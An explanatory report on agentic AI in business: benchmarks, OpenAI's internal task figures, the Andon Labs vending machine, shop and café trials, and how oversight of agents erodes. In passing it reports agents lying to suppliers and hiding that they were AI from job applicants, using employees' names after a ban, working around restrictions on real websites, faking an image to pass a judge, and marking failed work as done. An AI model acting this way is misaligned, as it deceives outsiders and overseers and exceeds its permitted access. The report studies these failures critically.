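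The index is the best evidence that agents can finish whole pieces of work to a standard a client would pay for. It is weaker evidence of how well they could run a purchasing department. Much of the work is design and media, and each project ends with a file that the client can inspect before accepting it. An agent's mistake on one project doesn't carry over to the next. This may be why Fable 5.2 leads the index but ranks 12th at selling snacks.

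*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capability.

### OpenAI's figures for its own agents

OpenAI's researchers give agents thousands of dollars' worth of real work every day. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October its agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

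Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table below combines OpenAI's breakdown with more success rates from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows are specific tasks.

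| Work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The agents were best at watching and explaining, and worst at building or making changes. If office work follows the same pattern, a company would get good results from an agent with read access well before it could trust the same agent to make changes. But AI research is very different from accounts payable, and posting an invoice is much simpler than writing software that serves millions of users.

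Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these figures are not test scores. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in that choice, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. The success rate could rise as researchers learn what agents are good at, or fall as they hand over more ambitious tasks. OpenAI's September charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, according to The Rundown AI. Fortune (2026) reported the same month that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

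Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate agents' progress. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks predicted. He thinks benchmarks exaggerate because test makers favor clear-cut tasks that a program can mark. This explanation is plausible and fits the Epoch result. However, the comparison is imperfect because benchmark tasks stay fixed, while OpenAI's researchers keep changing theirs.

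### Whether an agent reports its own failures

An agent that reports its failures is much less trouble than one that marks failed jobs as finished. Suppose an agent completes 80 jobs out of 100. If it marks all 100 as finished, 20% of its finished work is wrong. If it flags 18 of the 20 failures, it marks 82 jobs as finished, and only two of those (2.4%) are wrong. It would then be safer to leave unsupervised than an agent that completes 95 jobs and flags none of its failures, which would leave 5% of its finished work wrong.

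The share of jobs reported as finished that really are finished is one of the most useful numbers a company could have, but the main office benchmarks don't use it as their headline score. The evidence on it is mostly indirect. TechRadar reports from OpenAI's study that agents often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 flags results it can't reproduce on long runs, but this is the seller's description rather than a measurement.

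Some false reports are honest mistakes. The vending agent that thought its stock had arrived could not have reported the problem, because it hadn't noticed one. Andon Labs finds that models often misremember prices, so it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra never lied in the vending tests, but the newer GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers. An agent that deceives a supplier to get a discount may still be truthful with its own company, but it would be unwise to count on that.

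Many jobs leave a definite record that separate software can check, so the company doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. Software can confirm that an invoice is in the ledger, for example, much as τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one. This method doesn't work for a report on which supplier to choose, where the mistake may be in a paragraph that reads well.

### What the tests leave out

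*Vending-Bench 2* has one model run the same business for a year, but at a real company the accounting software changes, the manager who wrote the instructions leaves, and the AI provider retires the model. A replacement model may be worse at the job even if it is better overall. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235 with its vending machine, while the older Opus 5 made $11,182. A company that has spent six months building trust in one model therefore has to test its replacement too.

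The vending agent also has one employer and one goal, since under its instructions only the bank balance counts. An agent that chases late payments might hear from the finance manager that a customer must pay this week and from the sales manager that nobody should upset that customer before a renewal. It should probably ask the two managers to settle the matter between themselves, but a test with one score gives an agent little reason to learn to do that.

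Some business tests include adversaries in the form of dishonest traders, but prompt injection usually has its own tests. A company therefore gets one figure for completed work and another for resisted attacks, often from different set-ups, and can't assume that an agent will achieve both at once. Progent, for instance, blocked most attacks but roughly halved the number of office tasks its agent completed.

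Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that real tasks are tied to other tasks, that their goals shift, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Even tests made up of clearly defined tasks are becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely. METR, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could do software tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

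The way quality is judged can change which model ranks higher. Anthropic's November table gives two results for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. When judges used a checklist, Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%. On Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons of the work, Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead, 1800 to 1785.

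## What happened when agents were given real authority

Andon Labs, which built the vending-machine simulations, has also put agents in charge of real businesses, because simulations leave out things real people do, such as walking out of a shop or turning up late for work. It started in 2025 with a vending machine in Anthropic's office, then opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm in April 2026. In the shop and the café, the agents had all four kinds of access at once: information, money, decisions and communication.

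| | Vending machine | Shop | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 3.7, later Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, later Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, later GPT-5.5 and a newer OpenAI model |
| Starting money | Undisclosed | $100,000 | 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) |
| Main tools | Web search, notes, Slack, price setting | Company card, internet, phone, Slack, security cameras | Email, phone, Slack, supplier accounts |
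| What people did | Restocked and approved purchases | Signed the lease, employed the staff, ran the shop floor | Made coffee, received deliveries, fixed technical problems |
| Result | Losses, then mostly profitable weeks by December 2025 | About $61,000 left after five months | 18,486 kronor left in June, under ten purchases on most days in November |

### The office vending machine

The first trial lasted about a month in spring 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the "shop" was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, so its emails never reached a real supplier.

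The agent lost money, largely because it was too agreeable. Anthropic's employees talked it into discount codes and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

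At one point the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not determine what caused this.

By August 2025, seven such machines were in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their total sales at just over $14,000 and says that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold $50 credits for $1 each during a "happy hour". A customer ordered 1,000 of them, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credits. It later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the happy-hour orders. Staff also reviewed outgoing email and stopped a message in which an agent asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license its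 algorithms to a vending business.

Results improved in the second half of the year. The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December. The agent had newer models and better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure, as the agent now had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

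Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the number of refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the agent it supervised and had many of the same blind spots.

Some of the improvement may have come from the customers, since Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who got a machine of their own, manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The agents at Anthropic were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic never gave the agents a way to pay, so a person checked every purchase.

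### The San Francisco shop

The shop, Andon Market, removed that last restriction. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card. Forbes BiH's *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara* describes Luna's control over the money as complete within preset limits. Nobody told Luna what to sell, and it chose books, candles, board games and branded clothing.

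Luna set up much of the business competently. It found painters on Yelp, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. It also arranged a security system and waste collection. People signed the lease and helped when Luna got stuck on permits, according to Soha's *AI trong kinh doanh*.

Within five minutes of starting, Luna had advertised for staff on three job sites. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that about a hundred people applied and 20 got an interview. Luna turned down computer science and physics students who were curious about the experiment because they had never worked in a shop. The interviews were calls of 5 to 15 minutes in which Luna did most of the talking. It was much less selective at this stage, accepting about half the people it spoke to.

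The agent also sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked, on the grounds that disclosure might put off good candidates. Success reports that the agent set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. Any legal claim over this would be against Andon Labs, which formally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their wages.

It is unclear how much Luna decides alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, gives the agent's own account of making dozens of daily decisions on orders, prices and schedules, most of them without human input, and taking broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". A clerk, Felix, gave IEEE Spectrum a different impression in remarks that Slashdot quotes: "It's almost like I'm running the store". A separate monitoring system checks Luna's behavior against its instructions and alerts Andon Labs to violations.

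The day after the opening, nobody came to work because Luna had got the schedule wrong. It messaged all the employees and persuaded one to come in for the afternoon.

### Twenty-seven late arrivals and one dismissal

Luna was an extremely lenient manager. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report, says that employees arrived late 27 times in about four months and that Luna responded each time with some version of "no worries". It approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. When an employee asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money through Venmo, where it had no account. It also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel, which it couldn't take back.

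One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy, but the handbook containing it disappeared from its memory. On 14 August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss this worker, and the news spread as the first case of an AI firing a person.

However, people made much of the decision. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. LobsterBlog, drawing on a TIME article, adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning and proposed dismissal only after a manager made clear that this was the desired outcome. Staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. If that account is right, Luna had neither formal nor real authority over the dismissal.

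*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) also reports that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew approval, but the worker bought them anyway. A Slack message withdrawing permission does not stop an employee who has the card from using it.

Andon Labs replayed the case on seven models. Its announcement, which Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* reproduces, says that Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 and that most models would have done the same. If the replay included the same prompting, the result mostly shows that models act on a strong hint from their employer, and provides little evidence about when they would have acted without one.

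Luna was still lenient after moving to a newer model, Claude Fable 5. In July, an employee warned of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". News Anyway places this after the dismissal, which would mean the dismissal happened some weeks before Andon Labs announced it. Luna also moved quickly to fill the vacancy, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview.

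Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner. He also worries that models could become too harsh, because developers increasingly train them to pursue goals ruthlessly. One recent model in the simulated businesses refused most refund requests, which gives that worry some support. A company that replaces a lenient model could therefore get a harsh one without asking for it.

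### What the shop lost

Reports of the shop's finances conflict. Entrepreneur says the shop is "down $62,000", but SFGate, a local news site whose reporter visited in September, wrote that the original $100,000 was down *to* $60,000. LobsterBlog gives an exact balance of $61,186 after five months, which is the best figure available and agrees with SFGate's. That balance means the shop had lost $38,814, and Entrepreneur probably mistook the remaining balance for the loss.

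If Luna's account pays the rent, five months' rent ($37,500) accounts for nearly the whole loss. The balance may leave out other costs. SFGate reports that revenue lags far behind what the AI model costs to run, and two full-time wages in San Francisco would also be a large expense for a shop with so few customers.

Luna estimated that the shop would break even at about $500 in sales a day. That looks optimistic, because rent is $250 a day, which leaves $250 for stock, wages and the model.

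The SFGate reporter found no customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon, although the street gets plenty of passers-by. To buy a can of Olipop, a soda, the reporter had to pick up a telephone and order it from Luna, which replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The clerk was at the counter but wasn't allowed to make the sale.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs gave the café to an agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona obtained permits, hired baristas and opened accounts with bakeries and wholesalers. The BankID barrier raised its costs because it didn't get to look for the cheapest electricity supplier. Vedomosti reports that Mona signed a three-year fixed-price contract with Vattenfall, a large Swedish power company, because Vattenfall didn't ask for BankID.

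Mona's orders often made no sense. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When told that the staff couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see. On some days Mona missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

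Mona's mistakes also took up the time of people outside the café. It wrote to the alcohol licensing department under employees' names, and it sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when trying to undo an order. Willison objects that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a person should approve any outgoing action that affects others. Approval would take little work at a café, which sends few such messages a day. It would also make the trial a poorer test of how an agent acts unchecked, which is what Andon Labs wants to find out. But Willison's objection seems right as far as the suppliers and officials are concerned, since the test takes up their time.

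The café spent its money quickly. In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that it had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of just over $21,000, with much of the spending on one-time setup costs. In June, a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left from a larger starting budget of 300,000 kronor, so Andon Labs may have added money in between. Ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports spending of about $38,000 and revenue of $9,000 under Gemini, which fits the loss shown on the screen.

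By June, Andon Labs had moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare it with the previous model. A barista told Nextgov that the new version checked stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns, although it had not ordered any for the café. It also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a 5 a.m. delivery when the café was locked and the driver had no key.

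GPT-5.5 gave more weight to costs and cut the orders, eventually by too much. During the summer, after some pastries went unsold, Mona stopped buying pastries and fresh food. By November, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, the only food left was a packaged chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left. By then Andon Labs had upgraded Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but it hadn't reversed the decision.

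Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. Even at $10 each, those sales would bring in less than $100 a day, which wouldn't pay a barista's wages. On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

### Five causes of failure

The failures have different causes, and a better model would help with some of them much more than with others.

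| Cause | Vending machine | Shop | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Couldn't easily see what it had paid for stock | Mistook a fixed electrical cover for a loose coaster | Had never seen the kitchen or the street |
| Poor judgment | Sold $50 credits for $1 | Approved leave that closed the shop | Stopped buying all fresh food |
| Weak memory | Brought back discounts it had just abolished | Lost its own handbook | Forgot earlier orders and bought the goods again |
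| No legal standing | Hardly tested, since people made the purchases | Andon Labs had to sign the lease and employ the staff | Took an electricity contract without comparing suppliers |
| Little demand | Charged $3 for a soda that was free in the next fridge | Sold candles and games that few people wanted | Had few customers, and drove some away |

Missing information was the easiest problem to fix. The vending agent became much less likely to sell at a loss once it could see what each item had cost. A list of the café's kitchen equipment would presumably have prevented the egg order, and a barista could have written one in a few minutes.

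Memory is a more awkward problem because a business produces more records than a model can hold in its context. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, quoted in Landymore's (2026) *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, explains that Mona has no memory of an old order once it drops out of the context. A conventional stock system would catch forgotten orders, as it does for human managers.

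Some apparent memory failures were probably due more to poor judgment. Luna had lost its attendance policy, but it didn't need one to identify opening the shop 91 minutes late as a problem. It had information about the delay and recorded it as no issue. Andon Labs and Anthropic both suspect that training models to be helpful assistants makes them too accommodating, which would explain both the discounts and the leave requests.

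The pastry decision is a particularly clear error of judgment. Suppose a bun costs the café 12 kronor and sells for 40, and an unsold bun is worth nothing. One more bun is worth ordering as long as

40 × (chance of selling it) > 12,

which means a chance above 30%. The café should therefore keep adding buns until the chance of selling one more drops to 30%, even though the last bun will then go to waste more often than it sells. An order that never leaves any waste is too small.

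Mona may have made this mistake partly because its records showed the cost of discarded buns but not the customers who found no buns and left. The baristas saw these customers every day. To use what they knew, Mona would have had to ask them, or Andon Labs would have had to let them overrule Mona.

The agent's lack of legal standing cost money but never stopped either business, because a company backed the agent and could sign for it. Any ordinary employer could do the same for its own agent.

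Demand is the hardest cause to judge. A good human manager might also have failed to earn enough from a gift shop to cover its $7,500 monthly rent, and many new cafés lose money in their first months. But Luna was responsible for choosing what to sell, so it was partly responsible for the weak demand for candles.

### How much three trials can prove

The trials show that an agent with a card, a phone and an internet connection can open a real business, hire people for it and keep it supplied, with some human help, since one success is enough to establish that this is possible. They also revealed kinds of failure that had not appeared in simulations, such as the delivery to a locked door.

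These experiments can't show how often agents fail, or whether they manage worse than people. Andon Labs chose the businesses, wrote the instructions and decided when to intervene. It also changed the models partway through, so the café's move from over-ordering to under-ordering could be due to the new model, the season or the shrinking bank balance. There was no second café with a human manager and the same budget. A fair comparison would need several businesses run by agents and several run by people, and the rent would make that expensive.

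Publicity also distorts the results, in both directions. Some customers came because an AI ran the business, which raises sales for a while, and others came to trick it. The employees knew that researchers were reading their messages to Luna, and they may have been more patient with it than they would be with software their employer had bought to save money.

Andon Labs also has an interest in the outcome, because in September 2026 it opened a waitlist for other people to have agents run companies on Pion, the platform it uses to run these businesses. But it has published many embarrassing failures, which makes its reports more credible than most suppliers' accounts of their own products.

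### What ordinary companies let agents do

Companies that use agents for everyday work usually give them much less freedom than Luna had. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams in depth. Of the agents in use, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to judge the agents' output. University researchers led the study, so it has less of a commercial slant than a supplier's survey. But its respondents build agents and may not know how closely users check the work.

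Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, examined about a million tool calls that customers' agents had made through its API. It estimated that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all the calls were in software development, while finance and customer service each accounted for a few percent.

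These figures come from a company that sells the models, and one of its models did the classifying from limited context. A share of tool calls is also an odd measure of authority, because an agent might make 200 calls to read records and one to pay a supplier. The payment would be about 0.5% of its calls but carry nearly all of the risk.

As programmers in the same study gained experience, they gave agents more freedom. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many had apparently moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This works well for code because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but it would work badly for payments, where an interruption may come too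 late.

The best-known large deployment is in customer service. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. The assistant dealt with refunds, returns and disputed payments, and Klarna said it did as much work as 700 full-time staff. In 2025 the chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company started recruiting people for this work again.

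Klarna's assistant was connected to real accounts and handled far more cases than Luna or Mona ever will. But each case was short, came from a known customer and was covered by an existing policy, and customers could ask to speak to a person. An agent can handle many such cases without having to decide what the business should sell.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents can also affect outsiders when nobody meant to give them authority over real systems. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

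Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal. Its count covers only the incidents it found and chose to describe, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Still, the incidents happened at Anthropic, which knows the model better than any customer does, so they are hard to blame on an inexperienced user.

Andon Labs had a similar problem on a smaller scale when it banned its café agent from using employees' names and the agent then used another one. In both cases, the agent could still do what it wasn't supposed to do. Andon Labs repeated the instruction. Anthropic removed the connection and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but Anthropic can no longer use those tests to see how Claude behaves on a live website.

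## Whether the remaining limits will weaken

Limits on agents can be tightened as well as loosened. Anthropic, for example, lifted a limit on its test agents' access to the live internet and later restored it. How a limit changes depends largely on its source. Engineers can weaken technical limits, which come from what systems or models can do. Chosen limits, which are set by law or by an organization, last until someone changes the law or decision.

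| Limit | Technical or chosen | Movement since 2024 | What could reverse the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Mostly technical | Much weaker | Software makers and websites that block agents or charge them |
| Cost | Technical, plus sellers' pricing | Weaker for a given quality of work, though many bills have risen | An end to subsidized prices, or a shortage of chips |
| Reliability | Technical | Weaker, but still serious for long or varied work | A replacement model that is worse at a particular job |
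| Identity | Technical between companies; chosen where a law or service demands a person | Weaker inside companies, little changed outside them | Stricter identity checks after a wave of fraud |
| Manipulation | Technical | Weaker against known attacks | New kinds of attack |
| Human review capacity | Attention is a human limit, but companies choose how many reviewers to employ | Tighter, because agents produce more work to check | Software that checks results against records |
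| Law | Chosen | Slightly tighter | Countries that relax their rules to attract investment |

### Connection and identity

The difficulty of connecting agents to company systems has eased more than any other limit. A standard protocol and AI-written connectors have removed much of the programming work, and counts of public connectors document both trends. Agents have also become better at operating old programs through their screens. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the long workflows of OSWorld 2.0, at a simulated speed of roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. An agent that takes 40 minutes per task is better suited to overnight work than to helping a customer who is waiting on the phone.

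The remaining barriers are increasingly commercial. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, and a maker of accounting software could block outside agents in order to sell its own. A better model would not remove this barrier, because a company that wanted to use an outside agent would still need the software maker's consent.

Identity has become less of a limit mainly inside companies, where existing sign-in standards work. The World Economic Forum distinguishes those cases from agents that meet on one shared platform, whose owner can enforce common rules, and from agents that meet across platforms with no central authority. For the last group, it mentions several early proposals, including an "agent passport", a credential with which an agent could prove what it may do and which countries' rules it meets. Even a working passport would help only where the other side accepted it. Swedish authorities,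 for example, could accept one soon or keep requiring BankID for many years.

### Cheaper models, larger bills

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, the cost falls about 13-fold in a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

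The price of a given level of performance falls by an average of 66% a quarter when that level is new, but by 32% a quarter two years later, possibly because AI companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Other estimates of the yearly fall, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about threefold on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. The full study behind the 13-fold figure, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of office work.

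Many companies' bills have risen anyway. According to Business Standard's *Tokens to usage*, an agent can use 10 to 100 times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot, because it plans, retrieves documents, calls tools and checks results. If prices fall 13-fold a year, it takes about 22 months for them to offset a hundredfold increase in tokens. That assumes the company keeps using models of the same quality, but companies often want the newest one. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reported in April that one Nvidia team's computing cost far more than its employees, and that Uber's engineers had already used up the company's AI budget for the year.

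By May, companies were cutting back. The Straits Times' *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (2026) describes firms that break a job into steps and give each step to the cheapest model that can handle it. One consultant put the price per million tokens at $15 for a large model and five cents for a small one. A startup adviser quoted in the article says investors have been paying part of customers' bills. If so, some of the measured fall in price is a discount that could end.

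But higher spending does not explain all of the technical progress. Redwood Research found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete kept doubling about every three months, even under its strictest cap on the cost of AI relative to the cost of human labor. This result may somewhat overstate AI's abilities, because the systems may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

A company that checks its agents' work may spend less on the model than on the checking. Suppose an agent uses $1 of model time per invoice and an employee takes five minutes, worth $5, to check it. If the model's price falls 13-fold, the total drops only 15%, from $6 to about $5.08. Reducing human review is then the obvious way to save money. Business Standard's *Rising AI token usage strains company cost structures despite lower rates* quotes an industry figure warning that tokens and human correction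 together can quickly cost more than a process run by people.

### Reliability and the people who check it

Agents still struggle in recent tests that include ordinary office clutter. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes ShellBench, which includes emails, receipts, calendars, outdated information and phishing messages. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded on all three tries at fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. Across the whole test, 15.7% of attempts broke at least one safety requirement, and a company that checked only results would miss some of these violations because some of those attempts produced the right result.

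In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems some of Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The highest-scoring systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. In an earlier trial by one of Epoch's researchers, AI had failed every task. The two trials used different scoring, but they suggest that AI systems have made real progress and still don't produce finished work.

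Agents can also produce more work for people to check. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's computing capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If a company's agents handled 4.6 times as many cases and it hired no more reviewers, reviewers who once checked every case could check only 22% of them. Some checks have also become harder to do by eye. US adults could identify AI-generated images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but for models released since 2025 the figure is only 54%, close to guessing. A photograph of damaged goods is therefore weak evidence for a refund claim.

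AI reviewers are not yet a good substitute for human ones. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI ones. The AI judges ranked the models in the right order, but gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. A judge had to open and inspect the 3D model to catch this. Such AI judges can help a company choose between agents, but they are much less suitable for approving an agent's work.

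Attempts to manipulate the best-protected agents also succeed far less often now than in 2024, but the published rates cover only attacks that the testers thought of.

### How checks disappear

A permission meant to last two weeks can last for years. Suppose Maria, the accounts payable clerk, goes on leave, and the company lets its agent post invoices until she returns. When she comes back, leaving the permission in place won't disrupt the work, and withdrawing it would give her more to do. NIST's list of common mistakes suggests that such leftover permissions accumulate.

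The World Economic Forum describes a related route, in which employees build an agent for their own use and other teams then adopt it. By then it may reach company systems that nobody formally approved it to use. The Forum wants such an agent to go through the normal approval process once it starts working across teams or with those systems. Expiry dates on permissions would also help, because access would end unless someone renewed it.

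Competition could remove checks even if everyone remembers them. Armour and Eidenmüller, two Oxford law professors, argue in *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020) that if algorithms outperform people, competition will eventually force businesses to operate without human decision-makers. They base this on economic theory and offer no data for it.

The pressure can exist even when a check is worth its cost. Suppose two rival firms each process 1,000 invoices a year with a 1% error rate, and that 99% of errors cost $100 each while the other 1% cost $100,000 each. One firm reviews every invoice at $5 each and catches 70% of the errors, while the other reviews none. In a year without a large error, the first firm spends $5,000 to prevent about $700 of losses, so it ends up about $4,300 worse off than its rival. The rival has only about a 10% chance of a $100,000 loss in any given year. Review saves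 money on average, but the firm that skips it does better in about nine years out of ten and could undercut the careful firm on price in those years.

Competition can also push companies to give work back to people, as Klarna's renewed hiring for customer service suggests. But customers notice bad service quickly, while they can't see that a payment check is missing until something goes wrong.

### What holds limits in place

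Cheaper AI helps attackers as well as companies. If prices fall 13-fold over the next year, writing 1,000 versions of a fake invoice will cost what 77 cost now. A defence that blocks 99.9% of attempts may then face many more of them. This is an inference from prices, not a measured trend, but it gives reason to doubt that a low success rate in a test will stay low in use.

Shared models create a different problem, because companies that use the same model can suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 through an agent's error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never get more than 20. If all the companies use one model and fail together, it will pay nothing in most years and $100 million about once a century. The average cost is the same, but the insurer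 must be able to pay $100 million in a single year. It will probably charge more, cap its payouts or refuse to cover such losses. In late 2025, several US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

Insurers could restore checks too. Many cyber insurers already require customers to use a second sign-in step, and they could also require human approval for large payments. Armour and Eidenmüller propose that any company without human directors should pay for unlawful damage its algorithms cause, even if nobody was careless. Because such a company might not have the money, they would also require it to buy liability insurance, with lower premiums for safer companies.

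Agents lack some knowledge because nobody has written it down. Companies can reduce this gap by recording more meetings and calls, though people may say less when they know they are being recorded. Questions that nobody has settled yet are harder. Enriques and Zetzsche (2020), in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, point out that companies leave many agreements incomplete on purpose, because providing for every situation would cost too much or leave the parties too little flexibility. If a supply contract requires "reasonable notice" of a price rise, the company's records won't show whether nine days is enough. Someone has to decide, and the supplier has to accept or dispute the decision.

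Governments can restore a limit faster than any of these forces can weaken one. The Decoder reports that the Center for AI Safety could evaluate Claude Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 freelance projects because the US government restricted access to the model during testing. A company using that model to process invoices would have had to switch models or process them by hand. The EU AI Act sets a more lasting limit by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. Armour and Eidenmüller also expect pressure to loosen limits, because countries that want AI investment have a reason to offer lax company law.

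### Three forecasts from before modern agents

In 2019 and 2020, law scholars published three forecasts about AI in company management. Software built on language models could not yet run a shop or answer a supplier's email, so later events are a fair test of the scholars' reasoning.

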